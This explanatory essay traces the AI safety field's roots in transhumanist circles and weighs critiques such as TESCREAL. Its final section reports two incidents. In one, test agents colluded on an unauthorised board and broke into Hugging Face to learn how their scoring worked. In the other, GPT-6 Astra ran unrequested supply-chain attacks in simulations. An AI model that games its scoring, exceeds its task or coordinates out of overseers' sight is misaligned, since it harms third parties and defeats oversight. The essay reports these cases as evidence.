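Longterm Wiki's *Foresight Institute* lists safe AGI among the technologies that Foresight now promotes, along with nanotechnology, biotechnology and longevity. In recent years Foresight has also given grants for AI safety. This change was fairly easy because Foresight had always been interested in AI, and because an organisation that wants to prepare people for powerful technology has to focus on technology that seems to be coming.

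Foresight's choice of projects differs from that of most funders in the field. It has called for proposals on computer security and cryptography, brain emulation, and safety in a world with many competing AIs. Members of the Extropians list discussed all three subjects in the 1990s. The third also resembles the old principle of spontaneous order, since the idea is that many AIs could keep each other in check. Peterson and Mark Miller, who both helped draft the nanotechnology guidelines in 1999, argued for this kind of future in *Gaming the Future* (2022), which they wrote with Allison Duettmann, then Foresight's head.

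The argument for brain emulation is that a mind copied from a person would start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both struggled to do. But researchers cannot yet scan and run a human brain, and companies are already training very capable AI by other means. The grants are therefore most likely to help if AI progress slows, or if a rough imitation of a brain is good enough.

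## How much of today's AI safety field came by this route?

People who say that AI safety grew out of transhumanism may mean that transhumanists first led it, that they supplied its ideas, or that most people who now work on it came to it through the same books and mailing lists. Memoirs and the records of the early institutes provide evidence on the claim about leaders. Testing the claim about ideas requires establishing who published what first, and testing the claim about today's researchers requires surveying them.

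### How the leaders say they got there

The evidence that this circle supplied the field's first leaders is strong and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Hanson all posted on the Extropians list in the 1990s, and each later founded or joined the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. It is harder to tell whether the books made their readers worry.

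The physicist Michael Nielsen commented on Vinge's essay in Hanson's 1998 symposium. He says in *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (Sina, 2025) that he came across Drexler's idea of grey goo as a teenager, shortly after reading *The Cold and the Dark*, by Carl Sagan, Paul Ehrlich and others, about how nuclear war might end life on Earth. That book affected him more, and he still remembers where he was sitting when he finished it. He was unsure what to make of such warnings, and he later saw the world deal with one of them, the hole in the ozone layer, by agreeing to phase out the chemicals responsible. He concluded that a problem may have a solution even if very clever people cannot see one.

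Drexler and the 1998 debate did not keep Nielsen from working on AI. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and that he only later began to doubt that it was wise. He considered campaigning against AI and taking his book on neural networks offline. He still takes grey goo seriously, and argues that something like it has happened at least twice on Earth, when life began and when oxygen built up in the atmosphere.

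Other prominent people describe different routes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that in his 1990s textbook he had asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, wrote on his blog in August 2023 that he had paid little attention to the worst outcomes until ChatGPT appeared.

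| Person | What they read or saw | When | What they say it changed | Where they said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* | 1996 | He knew how he would spend his life | Extropians list, 1998 |
| Legg | Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | About 2000 | He expected human-level AI within decades | TIME, 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Kurzweil | As a student | He became more interested in AI | Interviews, 2020s |
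| Mann | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2016 | The danger became real to him | *Lenny's Podcast*, 2025 |
| Nielsen | *The Cold and the Dark*, then Drexler | As a teenager | He was unsure what to make of such warnings | Sina, 2025 |
| Russell | The question in his own textbook | 1990s | He later made it his main subject | *Human Compatible*, 2019 |
| Hinton | Recent language models | By 2023 | He shortened his forecast and left Google | *New York Times*, 2023 |
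| Bengio | ChatGPT | 2022–23 | He turned to safety | His blog, 2023 |

Four of the eight credit a book from this tradition, but Legg and Amodei say Kurzweil gave them a reason to take AI seriously rather than a reason to fear it. Bostrom and Soares give science fiction little credit.

Memoirs like these are poor evidence of cause. People revise their memories to fit what they did later, and Yudkowsky's memoir leaves out his plan to launch the world's cities into space. Interviewers also rarely talk to readers who went into other fields. If 100,000 people read a book and fifty end up working on AI safety, all fifty may truthfully say that it changed their lives, although it had no such effect on the other 99,950. Measuring the book's effect would require comparing its readers with similar people who never read it, because a teenager who borrows a book about thinking machines is already unusual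 and might have reached the subject some other way.

### Which ideas are older than the Extropians?

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the Extropians. Muehlhauser traces a forerunner to the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1949 that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines. Above that level, he thought, each machine can build a more complex one, and the process "can become explosive". Two years later Turing predicted that machines able to think would soon surpass people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good wrote about an "explosion" in 1959, six years before his famous paper. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The Extropians got the idea from Good, partly through Vinge.

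Several people had also worried about machines that pursue badly specified goals. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning, in a 1960 essay, that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". In the same essay, Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Jack Williamson had written a longer story about the same danger, "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere with everything people do and lobotomise those who resist.

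In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, Minsky warned that the more freedom people give a program in how to carry out their wishes, the more they expose themselves to accidents. Russell's textbook credits him with the example of a program that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers so that it can prove a mathematical conjecture. Bostrom's 2002 example, in which a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device, is almost the same. Yudkowsky's early hope that a superintelligence would work out morality for itself also had a precedent. In 1982, Good suggested that since philosophers had failed to solve ethics in 2,500 years, people might build the machine first and ask it.

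Existential risk owes more to transhumanism. Fear of human extinction was common after the invention of the hydrogen bomb, and some writers had already explained why extinction would be worse than an ordinary disaster. In 1983 Sagan assumed that humanity might otherwise last ten million years, with about five billion people alive at a time and lives of a hundred years:

5 × 10⁹ × (10⁷ ÷ 100) = 5 × 10¹⁴

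Extinction would therefore prevent 500 trillion lives. The next year, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everybody. Neither man needed transhumanism to reach these conclusions. Bostrom's contribution was to put the permanent loss of a posthuman future in the same category as extinction.

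The circle therefore inherited two of the ideas and reworked the third. Its larger contribution was to treat them as problems that somebody should work on every day. Wiener and Minsky each had a large audience of scientists, but neither started a research programme on the subject.

### What Jan Leike owed them

Jan Leike, who later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledged his influences in his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. Most of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) is mathematics about idealised agents that learn by trial and error. In the conclusion, he cites Good on the intelligence explosion and quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk. He calls Yudkowsky a key populariser of the danger, but thinks Bostrom did more to make the topic credible. He also names Vinge as the first person to recognise that AI might be an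 existential risk, which overlooks Turing and Good. He seems to have learned this circle's version of the history.

Leike also thanks Yudkowsky's institute for enabling him to run research workshops. He thanks four friends for encouraging him to read more LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers. But he thanks his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, "first and foremost", and he built most of the thesis on Hutter's theory.

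One of his main results did depend on the institute's research. When two agents try to learn each other's strategies, each has to start with a list of possibilities that includes the other's real strategy, or it may never learn it. But an agent that considers every computable strategy is not itself computable, so two such agents are missing from each other's lists. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had developed a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. Leike used it to define a set of strategies that includes the agents reasoning about that set. He then proved that suitable agents, even if they start without knowing the game, come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, in which none of them could gain by changing only its own strategy.

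The thesis shows that by 2016 the circle was giving a machine learning researcher mathematics as well as a reason to worry. But it is by one student, who had the institute's support, so it cannot represent all researchers.

### Who works on AI safety now?

The answer depends on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. This would include the work of an engineer who stops a medical program from misreading blurred scans, even if she has never thought about superintelligence. A definition limited to catastrophes from advanced AI would exclude her work.

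In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) show how much the broad definition covers. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, added papers connected to eleven influential ones, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, like the blurred scans. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an agent would accept correction and what it might do if it could rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky and Brown had argued about those two questions in 1998.

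Their method exaggerates the contrast. They searched for words beginning with "robust", which was bound to turn up papers on noisy data, and they left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the other work appears. But their review is good evidence that a large body of research on making AI reliable grew out of ordinary engineering rather than the work of futurists such as Vinge. For example, machine learning researchers found in 2013 that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make a neural network misidentify it.

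No large survey has asked people in the narrower field what first convinced them. A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions one that asked, in effect, "what converted you", but it had only 70 respondents. At a meeting in February 2026, 59 people answered a survey about the arrival of AGI, spending priorities, and the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 (the median answer was 25 per cent), but it did not ask how they had come to work on the subject.

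The best substitute is the regular survey of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many work on AI safety, and others work on poverty or animal welfare. In one of the earliest rounds, respondents had most often first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, friends, or Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give to charity. In 2019, 14 per cent of 2,137 respondents named a personal contact, 9.6 per cent named LessWrong, and 9.6 per cent named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

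In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 16.3 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through personal contacts and 12.8 per cent through 80,000 Hours. In *EA Survey 2022*, which had about 3,500 respondents, 22.6 per cent named personal contacts, 13.5 per cent named 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent named a book, article or blog post of any kind. LessWrong had become less common as a first source. In the 2024 survey, just over half had first heard of the movement through outreach, such as an advertisement or a book by an effective altruist.

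So newcomers increasingly arrive through friends and careers advisers, and few can have started with Drexler or the Extropians. But the figures don't show what those friends had read, and the source that introduces a newcomer to effective altruism may not be the one that convinces them of the risk from AI.

Surveys of AI researchers in general have had different results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent prioritised existential risks. As in the LessWrong surveys, each person could give only one answer, so the figure leaves out people for whom extinction was a second worry. In another survey, of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned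 about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. Most of those who agreed must therefore have done so without knowing one of the circle's central arguments.

### How the streams joined

In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) trace the AI safety community to an old worry about a singularity and a concern about the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. Researchers with both concerns met at workshops within the large AI conferences because they had no conference of their own.

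Russell's work is the best example of academic safety research with its own origins. In the late 1990s he was studying how a machine could infer what people want by watching what they do. He later proposed that machines should remain uncertain about people's wishes. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. If it acts without asking her, the expected value is 0. If she knows the answer and the robot lets her decide, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot therefore has a reason to let her switch it off. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of the action's value, or if the owner often makes the wrong choice.

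Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treated stated goals as evidence of what the programmers meant, had a similar purpose. Russell started from different mathematics, but he had links to the circle. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed Friendly AI, and Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start his research centre at Berkeley.

Effective altruism also began elsewhere. Global health and poverty dominated its early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* The movement adopted its name in 2011, eleven years after Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. These dates do not support guneyulasturker's claim on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety "emerged from the EA community" and that the community's members made the first significant efforts to build the field. The claim is more plausible as a description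 of how the field got most of its people and money.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how these groups combined. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They date its beginnings to the early 2000s and identify four activities that sustain it:

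- Web forums and careers advice bring in new members.
- Forecasts of AI progress give members a common sense of how urgent the problem is.
- Research papers turn the concern into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

They illustrate the route with an imagined computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She takes a job building language models and reads in her spare time about how to make them safer. She doesn't need to read Drexler or Moravec, because Bostrom has already taken what he needed from the older debates.

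Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who argue that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Their account of recruitment fits the surveys of effective altruists, but because the paper describes a culture, it doesn't show what share of safety researchers belong to it. It also mostly leaves out engineers who work on noisy data. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and suggests that they gave up some of academia's strengths by doing so.

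### What if there had been no transhumanists?

When Muehlhauser published his timeline, Wei Dai asked whether it was worth finding out who first had each idea. Muehlhauser answered that the history could help people estimate how often people reach these conclusions independently.

People seem to have reached this concern independently fairly often, though less often than a list of names suggests. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's fiction when he predicted that machines would take control, Good had worked with Turing, and Minsky was writing an afterword to a story by Vinge, so these were not separate discoveries. But Wiener reached his warning about purposes through his work on automatic control, and Russell's textbook raised its question before Yudkowsky had published anything. The ideas would almost certainly have been available without the Extropians.

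Without the transhumanists, the field's organisations might have formed later. In the thirty years between Good's call for an association and Yudkowsky's founding of the Singularity Institute, no university or government set up anything similar. But the biologists who met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA had no movement of enthusiasts behind them, and they acted once the experiments became possible. If AI researchers had behaved in the same way, they would probably have organised when their own systems began to alarm them, some time between Russell's public warnings in 2014 and Hinton's in 2023. That would have been 14 to 23 years after the Singularity Institute began.

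Useful research would probably have been delayed less, because the early institutes were tiny and had no powerful systems to study. But thanks to them, the field already had trained people and interested donors when neural networks suddenly improved after 2012, and a respectable book by 2014. Without the circle, academics might have organised later than they did, since Russell knew its work and Bengio had heard the arguments for years before ChatGPT made them seem urgent.

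These are guesses, because the history happened only once. The circle also affected how fast AI advanced. Hinton's group in Toronto produced the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition without help from transhumanists, so powerful neural networks would have come anyway. But Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first large investor, and OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared DeepMind's new owner, Google. If both companies had begun later or not at all, researchers might have started work on safety later and still had more time before they needed the results.

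## Does the concern's origin count against it?

Some critics think this history discredits the AI safety field. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Gebru studies bias in AI systems and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres belonged for years to the circle the paper criticises.

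TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the singularity to make the world much better. Cosmists, such as Shane Legg's former employer Ben Goertzel, want minds to spread through the universe and eventually re-engineer it. The rationalists are the community that formed around LessWrong, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Torres's paper as part of the explanation for how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics, that they form a single "bundle", and that the pursuit of AGI they inspired harms people today. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

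### The link to eugenics

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises how Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its followers tried to improve the human population by encouraging people with traits they valued to have more children and preventing people they called unfit from having any. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see today's transhumanists as part of it.

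The best evidence for the link between transhumanism and eugenics is that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. An essay from the University of Fribourg argues that Huxley anticipated all the major concerns of today's transhumanists. It also argues that Max More was repeating basic eugenic ideas when he wrote that we must "consciously take charge of ourselves" and speed up our own progress.

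Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, adds evidence about Bostrom. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". He dismissed this danger, however, because IQ scores had been rising and evolution is far slower than technology. Torres also found a 1990s email to the Extropians mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom repudiated the email and apologised in 2023, but Torres objected that he had not withdrawn the claim about intelligence.

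A leading eugenicist popularised the movement's name, and at least one of its most influential members once expressed a racist view about intelligence. But eugenics is notorious mainly because governments used force. American states, for example, sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Transhumanists generally want individuals to choose their own enhancements, a position that philosophers call "liberal eugenics". In a conversation with Gebru published by Truthdig, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres answers that liberal eugenics would probably restrict freedom in practice. Even without any law, people who refused enhancement would struggle to find jobs if employers came to expect enhanced workers.

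That is a serious objection to human enhancement, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Wiener, Turing and I. J. Good worried about how machines pursue goals and how capable they might become. Their arguments do not depend on any view about human heredity.

### One movement or several?

Gebru and Torres argue for continuity mostly by showing that the same people keep reappearing. Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, founded an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped found longtermism. Truthdig compares the seven movements to towns that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them.

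This describes the leaders well, as the records of the Extropians list confirm, but it fits everybody else less well. Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the movements a "TESCREAList", but the first and last movements may share few members even if each shares many with the next. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in each movement also joined the next one, whatever they had belonged to before. After six steps, only 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, of the original transhumanists would have reached longtermism.

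Brennan replied in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly influence the future. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice, such as those about voting and free speech. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Torres explains this as a disagreement over how likely AGI is to kill everybody, among people who share a vision of the future. That may be so, but they still disagree about whether to build AGI or ban it.

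Brennan also points out that effective altruists can fear AI without being transhumanists. Gebru conceded something similar in a conversation with Torres, saying that the last three movements in the bundle do not have to be transhumanist, although she thought all seven share a habit of trying to maximise some kind of value. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that he was supposed to be great friends with cosmists, though he had never met one. Hinton and Bengio, who came to the subject late and by other routes, fit the bundle even less well.

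The thesis is more convincing about how the race to build AGI began. Legg had read Kurzweil, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind meet Thiel, and Altman was reading Bostrom shortly before he proposed OpenAI. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, presents the framework as an account of the race's root causes, not its consequences. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profit. By now, profit and rivalry might be enough to keep the race going. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, is also trying to build AGI, with no obvious influence from the Extropians.

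### Harm to people now

Gebru and Torres think the pursuit of AGI does harm whether or not anyone builds it. Engineers can test an X-ray-reading program on a large set of X-rays, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Such systems use a great deal of energy, and the environmental damage falls hardest on marginalised groups. Jaiswal also lists the complaints that companies avoid responsibility by describing their products as if they were people, and that they can call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products.

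The evidence about testing and energy does not depend on Huxley's writing. Many AI safety researchers also worry that nobody knows how to test very general systems. The complaint about companies that call themselves safety organisations is harder to prove, because it depends on whether talk of extinction protects them from criticism.

Torres also fears that longtermists could justify sacrificing people alive today for the sake of future people. Truthdig quotes a calculation in which Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. He then considers reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is

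10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom's own answer was 10²⁰ lives (a hundred billion times a billion), which is far less than his figures imply. Either number makes almost any sacrifice today look small.

Brennan replies that longtermists generally regard such conclusions as paradoxes to avoid, and that hardly anyone has devoted their life to AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance. The median guess at the 2008 Oxford conference was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction. If that were right, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive would be 400 million, which people can take seriously without counting future generations. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry more about it than about climate change. This seems right unless the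 risk is tiny, in which case the weight given to future people matters a great deal.

### How scholars have used and disputed the critique

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites Gebru and Torres to explain why AI safety research so rarely discusses racism. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the yearly total and overtook ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Eleven per cent of safety papers discussed harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

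Some of this gap comes from the method, which required the language models to put each paper in one category. The definition of ethics included discrimination, while safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper about racial discrimination would usually count as ethics. AI researchers in general also seem to neglect race. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on it, and 55 per cent of those appeared at three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven, or roughly one in 600. Transhumanism is unlikely to explain neglect that extends across machine learning.

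The paper's evidence about companies is more persuasive. Most leading developers' safety policies set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are partial exceptions. People can object to that choice without tracing it to eugenics.

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the related charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In their survey experiments with about 10,800 people, participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about funders, who have to divide a limited amount of money.

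Other recent work uses the critique more broadly. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats both the hopes for AGI and the warnings about it as fictions that help justify leaving control of the technology to a few people. It counts Hinton among the "cyberlibertarians" who give such warnings, although he has called for government regulation. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is more careful. It observes that longtermism can lead people either to criticise AI as an existential risk or to see AGI as necessary for humanity's future. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is in the eye of the beholder. Wiener's and Russell's work on machines with badly chosen purposes supports Lazar's point about the history.

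### Becker on the science

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks the futurists' science in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Like Kurzweil's other critics, he expects exponential growth to stop, and he argues that nobody has good grounds for thinking a mind could be copied into a computer. He also thinks Mars would be a hopeless refuge, because Earth would be easier to live on even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

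Becker adds that moving into space would only postpone the limits to growth. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in a little over 1,000 years and the entire galaxy's about 800 years after that. But the galaxy is some 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of it in time.

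These are strong objections to the more extravagant hopes, but AI could be dangerous even if nobody ever uploads a mind or settles on Mars. Becker's complaint that AGI is badly defined matters more, because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. But a machine could do great damage while people still disagreed about whether to call it AGI.

### Is it a religion?

Torres describes transhumanism as a "secular religion" that offers eternal life through technology, resurrection through cryonics, and a superintelligent god that may turn out to be a demon. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci had already argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil reproduced the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Grba notes that people often mock the singularity as "the rapture of the geeks".

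Some enthusiasts have made the comparison with religion themselves. In 2017 the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church, since dissolved, to develop and worship an artificial superintelligence, according to *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026), published by the Catholic site Aleteia. The Turing Church, whose host interviewed Max More, hopes to create God through technology, according to SRF's *Wenn Künstliche Intelligenz zur Religion wird*. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, Aleteia argues that people who have lost traditional religion still long for something beyond themselves, so they look for it in machines.

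The singularity's resemblance to a religious story may well explain why some people find it so appealing. Brennan answers that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that there is nothing sinister about this. A forecast can also resemble a religious story and still be true. People described nuclear weapons in apocalyptic terms, for example, and those weapons can destroy cities.

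A more useful question is whether believers change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and the record is mixed. Yudkowsky gave up his hope that a superintelligence would be good by nature, and later gave up Friendly AI. But when his early dates for the singularity passed, he kept the belief and moved the dates, and Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 despite many failed forecasts. Belief in superintelligence has also spread beyond this circle. SRF reports a study by the media researcher Michael Latzer in which 45 per cent of Swiss internet users said that they believed in a future superintelligence. The belief is therefore too common to be explained by membership of a sect, though that doesn't make it true.

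### When does an origin matter?

The usual reply to such criticism is that an argument's source does not settle whether it is sound. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, but medical researchers still use his methods because anyone can check that they work.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose a thermometer has stuck at 20 degrees. The room may really be at 20 degrees, but the thermometer gives nobody a reason to think so, because it would show the same number in a freezing room. Philosophers apply the same reasoning to beliefs in what they call debunking arguments. Guy Kahane set out their general form in 2011. Applied to the fear of AI, the argument would be:

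1. People in this circle came to fear AI through some process, such as wishful thinking or the influence of their friends.
2. That process would have made them fear AI whether or not it was dangerous.
3. A belief that comes from such a process is unjustified unless something else supports it.
4. Nothing else supports this one.

Their fear of AI is therefore unjustified, but this does not show that AI is safe, just as a broken thermometer does not show that the room is not at 20 degrees.

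The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose you start with a 10 per cent belief that AI is dangerous, and then learn that a group of futurists is warning about it. If they would certainly have warned in either case, you should stay at 10 per cent. If they had a 90 per cent chance of warning about a real danger and a 30 per cent chance of warning about an imaginary one, you should move to 25 per cent:

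(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

At worst, then, the origin of the warnings makes them worthless as evidence. It gives you no reason to go below 10 per cent.

### Did they want to believe it?

The fear of AI rests on two beliefs, that very powerful AI is coming soon and that it would be dangerous. The early enthusiasts had a motive to accept the first, because they hoped AI would save them from ageing and death. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this bias in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no clear tendency for people to place it within their own lifetimes, although more than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, so a sceptic might want somebody else to repeat the analysis.

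People who wanted the technology had a motive to overlook its danger, and for years several of them did. When Yudkowsky and Bostrom later took the danger seriously, they went against their own hopes, which makes premise 2 doubtful as applied to their change of mind.

But the people who raised the concern may have had motives besides hope for the technology. Truthdig quotes Muehlhauser's statement that the world "must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers", which flatters people in those professions. The institutes also came to depend on donors who feared AI, and an AI company may gain customers by hinting that its product is frighteningly powerful. A warning is therefore more credible from someone who loses by giving it than from someone who is raising money.

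Selection may matter even more than motive. Suppose a thousand people hear an argument and fifty find it convincing, for reasons unrelated to whether it is sound. If those fifty start a forum, every newcomer will meet fifty intelligent people who agree with each other. Yudkowsky's SL4 list worked somewhat like this. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence that the argument is sound, even if every member is honest.

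The debunking argument is stronger against the fear of nanotechnology, at least as Yudkowsky held it in 1999, when that fear gave him a reason to hurry the AI he already wanted to build. Drexler's position was less convenient for him, since frightening people about assemblers could reduce support for building them, though he also used the danger to argue for more research. Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology passed without an assembler, so little else supports the fear of an early war. The argument doesn't weaken Freitas's calculation of how much heat replicators would produce, because anyone can check his physics without knowing what he hoped for.

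### What can people check now?

Premise 4 has become harder to defend for AI, because people can now observe capable systems instead of only reasoning about them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This finding does not depend on the motives of people who fear AI, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI, which had good reason to wish it hadn't happened, then traced it to its own agents.

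Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar in a simulation, according to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026). In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task, although nobody had asked for one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

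Grba wrote in 2025 that there is no reason to believe software could adopt domination as its ultimate purpose without human input. Neither finding shows a machine doing that. But Omohundro and Bostrom argued only that a machine might use harmful means to reach an ordinary goal, and the agents at Hugging Face did so on a small scale. However, OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, and the British tests removed a safeguard, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour.

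Several larger claims still rest mostly on the older arguments: that AI will improve itself too fast for people to react, that a superintelligence could defeat every defence, and that one with badly chosen goals would probably kill everybody. Researchers can test part of the first claim by measuring how much AI accelerates AI research, and whether the acceleration continues as the problems get harder. Nobody can safely test whether people could survive a hostile superintelligence. Agreement among many people in this circle is weak evidence on that question, which leaves readers to weigh the arguments and Hanson's objections for themselves.
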